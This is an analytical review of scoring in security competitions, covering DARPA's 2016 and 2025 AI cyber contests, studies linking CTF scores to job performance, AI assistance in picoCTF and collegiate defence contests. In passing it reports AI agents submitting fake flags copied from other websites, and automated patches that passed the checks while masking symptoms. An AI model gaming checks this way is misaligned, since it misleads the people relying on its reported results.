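Shellphish, the most successful attacker in the final, would have gained 11,387 points from its exploits if it had never patched (the second row minus the last). That would have raised its score by less than 5%. Its patching, on balance, lowered its score by 12,613 points, so overall it scored slightly less than a system that did nothing.

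One of Team Shellphish's assumptions in the simulation was that once any team had used an exploit on a service, the same exploit would hit an unpatched copy in that round and every later one. This can overstate break-ins to the idle system, because attackers sometimes stopped using an exploit. DARPA's round-by-round data allow a check under a milder assumption, that an idle system is broken into only in rounds when an exploit worked against at least one team. The idle system then scores 258,500 points, again third place. This score implies that a working exploit was in use in 259 of 1,422 service-rounds, or 18%.

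That check assumes perfect availability. An idle system with Shellphish's bad luck in the first-round measurements would have scored about 253,950 and come fourth, just behind Shellphish itself. Teams may also have held back exploits, or tried them without success, because every rival had patched. Neither calculation includes these exploits, which would have worked on an idle system. Team Shellphish thought this unlikely to matter much, since ForAllSecure had left most of its programs unpatched and would have been a target.

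Both calculations also leave the rivals' scores unchanged. If Shellphish had done nothing, it would not have captured 402 flags, and its victims would have kept some of the points they lost to those break-ins. DeepRed was fewer than 4,000 points behind the simulated idle system and might have passed it. The idle system might therefore not have placed third, but it would still have finished close to systems that took teams months to build. If nobody had found any exploits, an idle system would have earned exactly half of the maximum score.

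This was not obviously a mistake in the rules. Simple patches can break exploits easily, so Team Shellphish considered some penalty for patching essential, even though measuring the side effects "led to some chaos". Users of a real service would also object to needless downtime. But the final deducted security points only for flaws that rivals exploited, so a system could leave a planted flaw open for the whole contest and still receive full security marks if no rival could exploit it. The qualifying round had avoided this problem by also counting known flaws that a system failed to patch.

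### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored repairs

In the second contest, the systems no longer attacked each other directly. Each worked on its own copy of the organisers' software, and most of the points were for repairs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the contest database, the systems' source code and discussions with the teams. Their group includes members of the winning team, two other finalists and the organisers, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in the findings.

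Seven finalists, chosen from 42 teams, ran their systems without human intervention for about 143 hours starting in late June 2025, and DARPA announced the results in August. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The scored part consisted of 48 projects drawn from 24 open-source programs written in C or Java, with 63 planted flaws in total. In 16 projects the systems had to search all the code, and in the other 32 they looked for flaws that a recent change had introduced or exposed.

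The organisers' scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), lists what a system could submit:

- **A proof of vulnerability**, an input that reliably crashes the program, earned 1 to 2 points.
- **A patch** that removed a flaw and passed the program's functional tests earned 3 to 6.
- **A report assessment**, a verdict on whether a supplied warning about the code was correct, earned 0.5 to 1.
- **A bundle**, which linked submissions about the same flaw, earned up to 7 points if the links were right and lost as many if they were wrong.

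The first three were worth less the later they were submitted. The organisers multiplied the full mark by 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × time allowed), so an immediate submission earned the full mark and a last-minute one earned half of it. A bundle linking a proof and a patch was worth half their combined points, and linking a supplied warning as well added up to three more points.

Each project's total was then multiplied by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. This penalized mass guessing much more than an occasional mistake. Suppose a system with six hours for a project submits a proof after 90 minutes for 1.75 points, a patch after three hours for 4.5, and a correct bundle of the two for 3.125, for a total of 9.375. One failed patch would lower *r* to 0.75 but the score only to 9.34. Five failed patches would lower *r* to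 0.375 and the score to 7.94.

In the semifinal a year earlier, a system could earn repair points only for flaws it had proved itself, according to *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) by Trail of Bits, a security company that later reached the final. A system therefore needed attack skill to show defensive skill. According to Zhang and colleagues, this put systems at a disadvantage if they wrote good patches but struggled to find flaws. The organisers dropped the rule for the final and accepted patches without proofs.

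The organisers also made the test of a patch harder. A patch had to stop every crashing input that they or any team had produced for that flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that a system therefore had to repair the cause of a flaw, because filtering out one input would no longer be enough. All patches for the same flaw faced the same attacks, which made them comparable in a way that services in the 2016 final were not. The test was still only as strong as the inputs collected, so it was weak when only one team had proved a flaw, with a single input.

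Attack skill still affected scores in two ways. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a new proof could defeat a rival's patch and lower that rival's accuracy factor. Bundles had a larger effect. At full marks and without a supplied warning, a team that only patched a flaw earned 6 points, while a team that also proved the flaw and submitted a bundle earned 12.

### Whether the best finders were the best repairers

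Zhang and colleagues give the scores by type after accuracy penalties.

| Team | Discovery | Patches | Report assessments | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
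| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Discovery accounted for 29% of the points teams earned, but its effective weight in the totals was 16%. Patches had an effective weight of 47%, bundles 37% and report assessments 0.4%. Patches and the bundles that depended on them decided the teams' ranking, so the organisers got the emphasis they wanted.

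The rank correlation between discovery and patch points is 0.64. It rises to 1 without 42-b3yond-6ug, because the other six teams rank in the same order on both. 42-b3yond-6ug ranked second on discovery points and sixth on patch points, but by its own account it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software. Its low patch score is therefore weak evidence of how well its system could write patches.

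Removing the team is reasonable for that reason, but the remaining six still aren't strong evidence. With seven teams, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.64 or more about 7% of the time, and a rough 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.2 to 0.94. The perfect match among the six also depends on some tiny gaps. Trail of Bits beat Fuzzing Brain on discovery by 0.1 points, and Theori beat Trail of Bits on patches by 0.7.

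The match is fragile, because it changes with the version of the scores used. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, lists points before the accuracy penalty. On those figures, Fuzzing Brain moves ahead of Trail of Bits on discovery, and the correlations become 0.61 with 42-b3yond-6ug included and 0.94 without it.

Even a firm correlation between the two kinds of points could have an uninteresting explanation. A system that crashed earned neither kind for the rest of the run. The rules also no longer required systems to prove a flaw before patching it, but all seven still generated patches mostly from proofs they had found themselves. Kim and colleagues kept that order so that their patches would be precise. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse did patch some flaws they hadn't proved, but they limited the number of these patches and held them until late. A system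 that missed a flaw therefore usually didn't try to repair it, which left no evidence of whether it could have.

DARPA's totals for the two rounds also suggest that most of the improvement in patching came with finding more flaws to patch. In the semifinal, DARPA (2024) counted 22 planted flaws found and 15 patched. For the final, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 54 found and 43 patched, out of 63. The share of all planted flaws that the teams found rose from 37% to 86%, and the share they patched rose from 25% to 68%. But among the flaws found, the share patched rose only from 68% to 80%. The comparison is loose because the two rounds used different software, budgets and rules.

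Giving patches less weight would have changed the order only slightly. If the organisers had valued a patch the same as a proof and ignored bundles and report assessments, Theori would have passed Trail of Bits for second place, and 42-b3yond-6ug would have passed Shellphish for fifth, 0.4 points behind Fuzzing Brain. Ranking teams on discovery alone would have changed the order more, putting 42-b3yond-6ug second.

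### What separated the teams

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, its closest rival. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, meaning whether a system kept working for the whole run. The organisers released the projects in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but levelled off after the third and fourth phases. The most likely trigger was a version of Wireshark, a network analysis program, that needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and after that its system produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them.

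The winner's system also had failures, such as silently doing nothing on the Java projects based on Apache POI, a library for office documents. Zhang and colleagues are careful about the causes of failures because the teams chose which records of their systems' activity to upload. They conclude that a high score shows some real capability, but a low one may reflect an outage or a strategic choice as easily as a lack of skill.

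They then tested simple techniques on each planted flaw in the laboratory. Standard fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the 63. Two patching tools, MultiRetrieval (a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system) and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, correctly repaired 31 and 33 when given a working proof of each flaw. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system that reliably applied these techniques to all the projects would have finished in the top three. The tools had an easier task because they didn't have to handle dozens of projects at once, and the comparison shows that much of the contest tested whether a team could keep a large distributed system running.

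This is construct-irrelevant variance in a measure of skill at repairing code. Whether it is also irrelevant to defensive competence is harder to say. A security tool shouldn't fail when a project fills the disk, and keeping systems running is a large part of a defender's work. But the contest tested whether the teams' own tools stayed up on infrastructure the teams had prepared, not whether they could keep somebody else's service usable during an attack.

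Accuracy penalties decided second place. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits about 220. The accuracy factor reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by 0.6, so Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million instead of the $3 million second prize. Of Theori's counted patches, 31.7% were accurate, compared with 79.2% for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's failures came in bursts on one or two projects, probably because its system generated patches in parallel without adequately checking for duplicates.

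This penalty is arguably a better measure of defence than the outages are. Open-source maintainers have to read what such systems send them, and a wrong patch wastes their time much as a false alarm wastes an analyst's. Still, the penalty measured caution as well as skill. Shellphish lost only 0.1 points and had all its counted patches accepted, but it submitted just 11.

### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

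A patch can stop every known crash, pass every functional test and still be a bad repair. Zhang and colleagues had two experts read their reference tools' patches that had passed all the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%).

Some of these patches hid the symptom and left the cause alone. For an infinite loop in a library that reads PDF files, the tools often just capped the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did. One to an image library produced the wrong colours along edges, and one to a file-compression library rewrote the links inside archives when it should only have checked them. Another patch stopped a crash by removing the code that released a block of memory, which introduced a leak. In the networking library Mongoose, the tools patched the source files named in the crash report but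 missed the combined file that the program was built from.

Zhang and colleagues put the corresponding rate at 16% to 21% for the more accurate contestants, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits. That figure comes from the share of counted patches that the scoring rejected, which can include other kinds of failure, so it isn't strictly comparable with the experts' review. The figure suggests that the best contestants did better than the reference tools. These contestants tested patches against several proofs, and Team Atlanta also had a language model judge whether a patch dealt with the cause. The tests of the reference tools used a model and a coding agent from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

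The organisers had expected the problem. Their guide forbids "Superman defenses", such as fixing a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory, and provides for further review of patches after the contest. Reviewers seem to have rejected some patches that had passed the automatic checks. Team Atlanta's incomplete logs show 41 patches passing those checks during the run, while the final statistics list 31, though some of the difference may be duplicates. A contest that relied on automatic checks alone would have overstated how much its entrants had repaired and favoured systems whose patches passed the checks without fixing the flaw.

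### What defence-weighted scoring fixed

The clearest improvement is that the 2025 contest no longer rewarded inactivity. A system that did nothing would have finished near third place in 2016 but scored zero in 2025. Lacrosse, which did almost nothing for most of the 2025 run, scored 9.6. Systems now earned points by dealing with flaws rather than from a lack of capable attackers. The organisers had their own proofs of the flaws, so a poor patch could fail even if no rival had noticed the flaw.

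Scoring repairs more heavily didn't widen the range of defensive work in the contest. The systems had no live service to keep running and no intruder to detect or remove. Report assessment was the closest task to triage, but it hardly affected the ranking. It was also a weak test, because 8 of the organisers' 13 warnings were valid, so a system that called every warning valid would have been right 8 times. The two teams that used a language model to judge all or nearly all the warnings, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, were right 10 and 9 times. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accepted a warning only if it matched a proof they already had, so they had no way to reject a false one.

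Planted flaws may also have been easier to repair than real ones. The systems found some flaws that nobody had planted, and these earned points too. Zhang and colleagues list 25 of them, in ten open-source projects. The teams patched 12, or 48%, compared with 80% of the planted flaws that they found. The real flaws were few and weren't a random sample, but the lower figure is the better starting point for predicting how such a system would perform on unfamiliar software.

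## Surveys and selection tests: what contest results say about human practitioners

Rescoring a contest can show what decided its ranking. An employer hiring a highly ranked player also needs to know whether the score predicts how well they will do the job, and that requires evidence from outside the contest.

### The study employers need

To test convincingly whether contest scores predict job performance, researchers would record applicants' scores before hiring and withhold the scores from the employer. They would include applicants who had never competed, because a study of contestants alone can't show whether contestants make better employees than other people. About a year after hiring, supervisors who didn't know the scores would rate each person's work, with separate ratings for defensive tasks such as monitoring and incident response.

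Such a study wouldn't need an enormous sample. If contest scores correlated .33 with job performance, as the average work sample test does, a study of about 70 hires with scores would have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the usual 5% significance level. If the correlation were .20, the study would need about 190 hires.

Nobody appears to have published a study like this, for defensive work or for any other security job. West (2024) studied the careers of cybersecurity alumni but left the link between competitions and later work roles to future research. Cole (2021) noted in *Investigating Cyber Performance* that researchers had not yet established how individual differences affect performance in cyber defence. The nearest studies measure confidence, job satisfaction, opinions or course marks.

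### Confidence and job satisfaction among former contestants

In *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition*, Wee, Bashir and Memon analysed 195 usable replies to a 2016 survey of people who had played in the CTF at New York University's Cyber-Security Awareness Week (CSAW). Of those replies, 88 came from people with cybersecurity jobs.

The survey's main subject was self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. Respondents rated their confidence in 20 security tasks, such as removing malware and reverse engineering. They also completed standard questionnaires on general self-efficacy and self-esteem, and reported their most recent contest score. Those with security jobs also answered questions about job satisfaction and how well they fitted in at their organisation. The table gives the correlations.

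| Outcome | Confidence in security tasks | General self-efficacy | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest score | .24 | −.05 | −.12 |
| Reaching the final | .17 | .13 | .10 |
| Job satisfaction | .32 | .33 | .29 |
| Fit with the organisation | .37 | .37 | .18 |

Confidence in security tasks accounted for about 6% of the variation in contest scores. That confidence predicted job satisfaction or fit no better than general self-efficacy did.

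Wee and colleagues reported no correlation between contest scores and either job outcome, and the other figures can't fill the gap. If confidence correlates *r*₁ with contest scores and *r*₂ with job satisfaction, the correlation between scores and satisfaction can lie anywhere in the range

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

With *r*₁ = .24 and *r*₂ = .32, that range runs from −.84 to almost 1. If confidence were the only link between the two, the correlation would be about .08.

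Even a strong correlation with satisfaction wouldn't answer the question, because satisfaction isn't performance. An analyst may enjoy a quiet job in which she misses intrusions, while a more careful colleague may be worn out by false alarms. All the answers also came from the same people, so anyone inclined to rate themselves favourably would probably do so on both confidence and job fit.

Respondents looked up their contest scores and reported them anonymously, so the researchers couldn't check them. Each score belonged to a whole team. Teams averaged five people, and one had 43. Wee and colleagues acknowledge that people who had bad experiences were probably less likely to reply, and that a survey taken at one time can't establish whether confidence came before or after success.

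Most of the 20 tasks involve defence or general administration, but the researchers combined all 20 into a single confidence score. The published correlations therefore don't show whether high scorers were more confident about defending systems or only about breaking them.

### Why a useful contest may not predict anything

Zeichick (2025), in *Confidence and Capability*, asked former National Cyber League competitors whether taking part had helped them. He contacted 62 alumni already working in cybersecurity and received 34 replies. He also emailed 6,013 recent graduates, of whom 47 (0.8%) replied.

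Respondents rated the league's effect on their motivation to learn at an average of 4.66, on their understanding at 4.49 and on their confidence at 4.22, apparently on a five-point scale. They disagreed more about how closely its activities resembled real security work. Zeichick is the league's commissioner, and he recruited many of the respondents because they already had security careers. The ratings are good evidence that some successful alumni valued the experience, but they don't show how typical those alumni are.

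The ratings also do not show whether contest scores predict defensive skill. If a contest improved every player's defensive skills by the same amount, all of them could rightly call it useful, but their ranking as defenders would not change, and their scores might be unrelated to that ranking. A contest that taught nobody anything could still identify people who were already good. To test prediction, Zeichick would have needed to match each respondent's league score to an independent rating of their work.

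Surveys of career interest have the same limitation. Dunn and Merkle (2018), in *Assessing the Impact of a National Cybersecurity Competition on Students' Career Interests*, found that interest in security careers rose among participants in CyberPatriot, a US youth competition. This increase may help with a shortage of applicants, but employers can't use it to choose between them.

### What a real validation study delivers

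The Swedish Armed Forces ran a study closer to the ideal, but it used an aptitude test instead of a contest. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) describes a three-hour, multiple-choice test for choosing conscripts to train as cyber soldiers, whose work includes detecting intrusions. Sixty-two candidates took it in 2020. The armed forces chose 30 of them, partly based on their results, and 27 finished the training.

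The researchers first checked the test's reliability. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a test's questions rank people, was 0.79 for the computer knowledge section and 0.86 for the cognitive ability section. When the 27 conscripts retook the test about 15 months later, the correlation between their two sets of scores was only 0.60. Training in between may have changed how they ranked, but the researchers thought guessing and outside factors such as poor sleep had probably contributed. Contest organisers rarely have a retest correlation, because players don't take the same contest twice under the same conditions.

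The researchers then compared test scores with marks from the training courses. The armed forces' existing test of general ability correlated .22 with course marks and explained 5% of the variation in them. The cyber test correlated .52 and explained 27%.

These conscripts had already done well on the general test, so range restriction made that test look like a weaker predictor than it was. The standard deviation of scores was 2.25 times as large among all potential conscripts as in the selected group (*u* = 2.25). The formula that gives the lower correlation among contest finalists can be reversed to correct for this, which raises the correlation from .22 to .45. The general test then accounts for 20% of the variation in course marks. Adding the cyber test raises this to 34%, if its scores are corrected only for the narrowing between the 62 candidates and the 27 who finished. Other assumptions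 about that narrowing give figures from 28% to 55%.

The sample of 27 people is too small for a precise answer, and a rough 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation of .52 runs from .17 to .75. Still, unlike any contest survey, the study estimates how much a score adds to information the employer already has. A test can add very little. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* describes a US Air Force cyber test that correlated .64 with students' grades. The general military entrance test correlated .73, and adding the cyber test to it barely improved the prediction.

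Course marks are also an imperfect measure of job performance, since a conscript can pass an exam on network intrusions and still miss a real one on duty. Academic courses favour people who do well on tests of general intelligence, and some marks came from group assignments. The Swedish researchers wanted ratings from superiors and peers, as well as results from security exercises, but had neither. Candidates also took a practical cyber test, the part of the selection most like a contest, but the study doesn't cover its results.

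Dreibelbis (2019), whose work the Swedish researchers summarise, compared 12 measures with superiors' ratings of 139 people in various cybersecurity roles. Learning orientation (.32), conscientiousness (.30) and problem-solving ability (.29) were most strongly related to the ratings. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with them, perhaps because employers had already screened for it. If so, a contest score that mostly reflects technical knowledge may be of little help in choosing among qualified applicants. A score that reflects persistence and quick learning could be more useful.

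The closest test of CTF puzzle scores against a separate outcome comes from a university course in Singapore. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses*, Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020) studied 37 students who did two homework assignments as individual jeopardy contests. Scores correlated .31 with exam marks, or .49 when the scores included optional bonus puzzles. The bonus puzzles probably raised the correlation because the median student had full marks on the rest. Some students may also have shared answers. In eight cases, a student submitted a flag that belonged to a different puzzle, and two of those flags were for puzzles the student hadn't yet unlocked.

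These correlations are respectable, but the exam and the puzzles covered the same course material. They suggest that CTF scores partly reflect what students know about security, but they fall well short of showing that the students can defend a network.

### The case for hiring from contests

The US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook organise CTFs to find and recruit talent, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Hack The Box, a security training company, markets its contest for corporate teams as a benchmark of readiness. Its *Cyber Skills Benchmark Report 2025* (2025) uses results from 796 teams.

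As director of the US Cyber Challenge, which runs competitions and training, former White House IT official Karen Evans told Federal News Network that excellence in competition could substitute for work experience in government hiring. Her academic record had similarly let her enter federal service two grades higher. Counting competition results would help people without a degree or a first job. In *Beyond the Classroom*, Manson, Zantua and Fowler (2025) argue from interviews that competitions give students experience they can describe to hiring managers. They report that students with a record outside the classroom earn more and get more job offers.

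Higher pay doesn't prove that contestants do better work, because if employers believe contestants make good employees, they will offer them more whether or not they're right. The research on skills has a similar weakness. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of competitions in schools, concludes that the skills transfer to professional settings, but its evidence includes students' success on CTF tasks and their own reports of what they learned.

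Self-selection makes it hard to separate a contest's effects from the traits of the people who enter. Tobey and Pusey's *Engaging Learners in Cybersecurity Careers* warned that competitions may mainly increase the interest of students who are already fairly skilled. This might not matter to an employer, who can still find capable people there, but the contest will miss those who had no chance to compete. CSET's *U.S. High School Cybersecurity Competitions* found that a cluster of schools repeatedly dominates two of the largest US contests, and that these schools often have above-average course offerings and student proficiency. A high score from one of these schools may partly reflect good teaching and equipment.

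Team scores can mislead an employer about individuals. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a university contest in which one member of a high-scoring team of three earned 60% of its points. All three could put the team's place on their CVs. Individual totals are also incomplete, because points don't record who organised the work or helped a teammate past an obstacle.

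**Practice effects** are harder to judge. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of a group of 800 people who competed in picoCTF in both 2021 and 2022 rose in percentile rank. They may have become better at security, better at this contest, or both, and people who enjoyed their first attempt were more likely to return. Experience isn't essential, though, since eight of the ten highest individual scorers in the contest that Tang and colleagues studied had attended at most two CTFs before. An employer comparing a newcomer with a veteran should at least ask how often each has competed.

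### What the puzzles leave out

For an employer who wants defenders, the most serious objection to contest results is the range of topics contests cover. *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (2021), the largest analysis of CTF topics, matched keywords in 15,963 published solutions to a formal security curriculum. Cryptography and network security were prominent, while human aspects of security, such as awareness of scams, were largely missing. Patching and configuration were among the ten most common topics only in attack-defence contests. Keywords are a crude measure, and players don't write up every puzzle, but the result is consistent with what jeopardy contests generally leave out.

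Some contests measure defensive skill better. Three of the nine categories in the National Cyber League's *NCL Category Alignment* (2021) are log analysis, network traffic analysis and forensics, all useful for investigating an intrusion. No category is dedicated to hardening, repair or recovery. One qualifying round of the US Cyber Challenge simulated incident response, and collegiate defence competitions let observers watch students keep a network running under attack.

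Official labels can obscure these differences. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the CSAW CTF under the workforce categories "Operate and Maintain" and "Protect and Defend", but notes that the skills vary by challenge, so an employer would have to look at the puzzles to know whether a high score involved any defensive work. US Cyber Games acknowledges in a post that it takes more work to connect CTF tasks to the jobs of the 95% of security professionals who aren't penetration testers. Skill in one kind of attack doesn't necessarily carry over to another either. *Battle Ground* (2023) notes that people who excel at exploiting compiled programs may not show promise at social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access.

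### How AI assistance changes a person's score

Until recently, a flag was at least good evidence that someone on the team could solve the puzzle. Kearns and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon examined six years of picoCTF records and found a sharp change in 2026.

| Year | Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
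| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

All of the top fifty teams in 2026 solved every puzzle, so completion time alone decided their order. The median time before anyone solved a hard puzzle fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five in 2026. Points couldn't be correlated with job performance in a validation study of those fifty teams, because they all had the same number of points.

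Kearns and colleagues couldn't see which tools players used. They infer that AI was the main cause because the puzzles were new and of similar difficulty, and because the fast solutions began as soon as the contest opened, which leaked answers wouldn't explain. The inference is reasonable, especially since some players' AI agents submitted fake flags they had found on other websites.

The evidence that AI has stopped people from learning is weaker. Among players whose second contest came after 2023, 41% improved their percentile, compared with 84% earlier. But a percentile depends on how everyone else performs, so if newcomers arrive with capable AI, a returning player can solve more puzzles than before and still fall in the rankings. The 84% figure also comes from a single pair of years, and 2022 had an expanded set of beginner puzzles. Kearns and colleagues doubt that a stronger field explains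 the whole drop, but they did not test what returning players could do without AI.

Tang and colleagues observed AI use directly in a 24-hour contest with 17 new puzzles. They gave 41 participants an AI assistant and analysed 2,299 messages. Among participants who reported little security knowledge, 64% of those reporting substantial AI experience achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those reporting little AI experience solved at most one puzzle. Skill with AI seems to have partly replaced security knowledge. However, the researchers measured AI experience by how many security puzzles people had already solved with AI, so some of the apparent AI skill may have been practice at puzzles.

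Security knowledge still mattered. The highest scorers generally had it too, and they gave the assistant better information and suggested more promising approaches. But the best fully automated agent, using a 2025 model, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for less than $100 and would have placed second among the human teams. A contestant could now get a very good score by starting an agent and submitting its answers.

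Whether AI assistance makes a contest score a worse measure depends on what the score is used for. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) distinguishes contests meant to find the fastest route to a flag, where AI assistance is fine, from contests meant to certify human skill, where it undermines the certification. Pylarinos (2026), in *Why CTFs Are Becoming a Critical Measure of AI Readiness*, argues that contests can now test how well people work with AI. He heads Hack The Box, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but security staff do use AI, and banning it could make a contest less like the job.

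Contest players can use AI carelessly with little penalty, because a bad command in a puzzle usually wastes only a few minutes. Participants in Tang and colleagues' contest typically sent the assistant the output of a suggested command within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. On a hospital's server, a bad command could delete records or interrupt a service, so an employer hiring defenders would want to know whether an applicant checks commands before running them.

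Kearns and colleagues recommend asking people to explain their solutions and to find errors in AI output, preferably while others watch. An employer could do this in an interview by giving the applicant an unfamiliar intrusion log and an AI-written response plan that contains a dangerous mistake.

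## Observing live defence competitions with student and AI teams

An interview exercise tests one applicant on one intrusion, but in a collegiate defence competition a team of students has to cope with about two days of attacks by professionals. These competitions are the only format that covers the full range of defensive work, so if any contest's ranking measures defence, theirs should.

### How the points add up

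*Rules and Requirements* (NCCDC, 2025) sets out the scoring for the 2026 season of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Teams gain points by keeping services up and completing injects, the business tasks that arrive throughout the event. They lose points when the red team breaks in, when they violate agreements on service reliability, and when they use recovery services.

Regional organisers choose their own scoring weights. The Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League divides the available points equally between services and injects, then deducts up to half of the total for red-team successes. Once a team reaches that limit, further break-ins lead to no more deductions. The ISEAGE guide gives 10% of the score to documentation and 5% to intrusion reports. Defence scores from different competitions can therefore reflect quite different mixtures of work.

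*Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues, 2018) describes how a single break-in could affect scores at the 2017 Mid-Atlantic regional. In one example, an attacker tried to take a particular file from a team's mail server. If the attacker succeeded, the red team gained 250 points and the defenders lost 250. The defenders could reduce the loss by submitting an incident report that explained what had happened, what it had affected and how they would fix it. Vague or incomplete reports earned nothing. Each team's leader also had to meet the fictional company's chief executive, who ranked the leaders on how coherent and responsive they were.

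Such reports test incident response, but a team that keeps attackers out has nothing to report. This does no harm when a report only reduces a penalty, because the team that prevented the theft still scores higher. It is more of a problem when someone treats the incident-response score as a separate measure of skill, because that score depends partly on how often attackers got in.

Service scores depend on what the checking software tests. A guide on the Tirefire website lists many ways for teams to raise their scores without defending any better. It recommends checks that log in and use a service as a customer would, and manual spot checks. NCCDC allows organisers to penalise or disqualify a team that misleads the scoring software into recording a broken service as working.

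### What went with success at the 2017 regional

Buchler and colleagues studied all 64 students on the eight teams at the Mid-Atlantic event. An observer sat with each team and rated it daily on 13 statements about teamwork, using a seven-point scale. The students filled in a survey about their skills, roles and years of competition experience. The researchers then used Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible strengths for a relationship, to relate these measures to four parts of the score. The table shows the share of variance in each part that each measure explained on its own.

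| Measure | Services | Injects | Red-team score | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and collaboration | .42 | .54 | .27 | .09 |
| Years of experience competing | .45 | .43 | .01 | .31 |
| Number of roles covered | .90 | .66 | .08 | .00 |

Collaboration explained about half of the variance in injects but very little in incident response. Experience explained nearly half of the variance in services but almost none in the red-team score. When the researchers analysed all three measures together, only the number of roles was independently related to services. Teams with more experience and fewer roles tended to do better at incident response, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that incident response requires depth and services require breadth.

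Eight teams are far too few to establish this pattern, and the difference between .54 and .09 could easily be chance. The published 95% interval for the .54 runs from −.03 to 1.13, although a share of variance can't be below 0 or above 1. The researchers seem to have multiplied each plausible slope by the observed correlation, which doesn't keep the result within those limits. A conventional calculation gives a range from under .01 to about .90. If the pattern is real, the total score combines several abilities that needn't go together, and an employer hiring someone to investigate intrusions should look at the incident-response score.

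Buchler and colleagues also set a lenient standard for calling a measure a strong predictor. They used the term when fewer than 10% of the plausible slopes were at or below zero, and they ran 12 of these regressions before combining the measures. The .90 for roles and services would be unusually high in any study of people, and with only eight teams it is probably an overestimate.

Another weakness of the observers' ratings is that the observers also delivered the injects to the team leaders, so they could see how a team was coping with the injects when they rated its collaboration. Their ratings of collaboration and leadership correlated at .95, which suggests that they were recording a general impression of each team. An observer who saw a team handle its injects smoothly might well have rated it highly on everything.

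Collaboration also predicted inject scores at the 2016 Mid-Atlantic event, which makes that link more credible than the rest. The near-zero link between experience and the red-team score was not replicated. *Team Performance In A Series Of Regional And National US Cybersecurity Defense Competitions*, which covers a national final and four regionals, found that experience strongly predicted scores for red-team defence, services and injects.

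The later result is encouraging, because a valid measure of defence should favour experienced defenders. However, the 2017 study measured experience of competing, so practice effects could explain part of the link. Competitors do prepare for the format. In UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), the captain of a team that reached the 2026 final says that every member had a list of actions to take as soon as the event began. Comparing scores with workplace experience would be a better test, because work gives people less practice at the contest itself.

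### How a professional exercise handles the same problems

NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence runs Locked Shields, an annual exercise for national teams of professionals. It involves more than 2,000 experts and about 5,000 virtual systems. Teams have one day to learn their network and then two days to defend it. Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė (2022), in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, draw on several years of helping to organise and score the exercise.

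Technical work usually accounts for 65–75% of the points. The rest go to tasks such as situation reports, legal analysis and dealing with the media. The organisers make the same total number of points available for uptime as for resisting attacks, because otherwise a team could gain by taking its systems offline to protect them.

Teams still lose uptime mostly through their own actions. The red team first attacks the confidentiality and integrity of data and leaves attacks on availability until the final stages, so when a service stops working before then, an overprotective defender has usually caused it. These teams would count as successful in a contest that scored only break-ins.

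Software can miss this kind of damage. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes the automated checks, but Locked Shields also has people who play ordinary users. When something doesn't work for them, they open a support ticket, and the team loses more points the longer the ticket stays open. These users can catch a team that has set up a dummy service to pass the automated checks.

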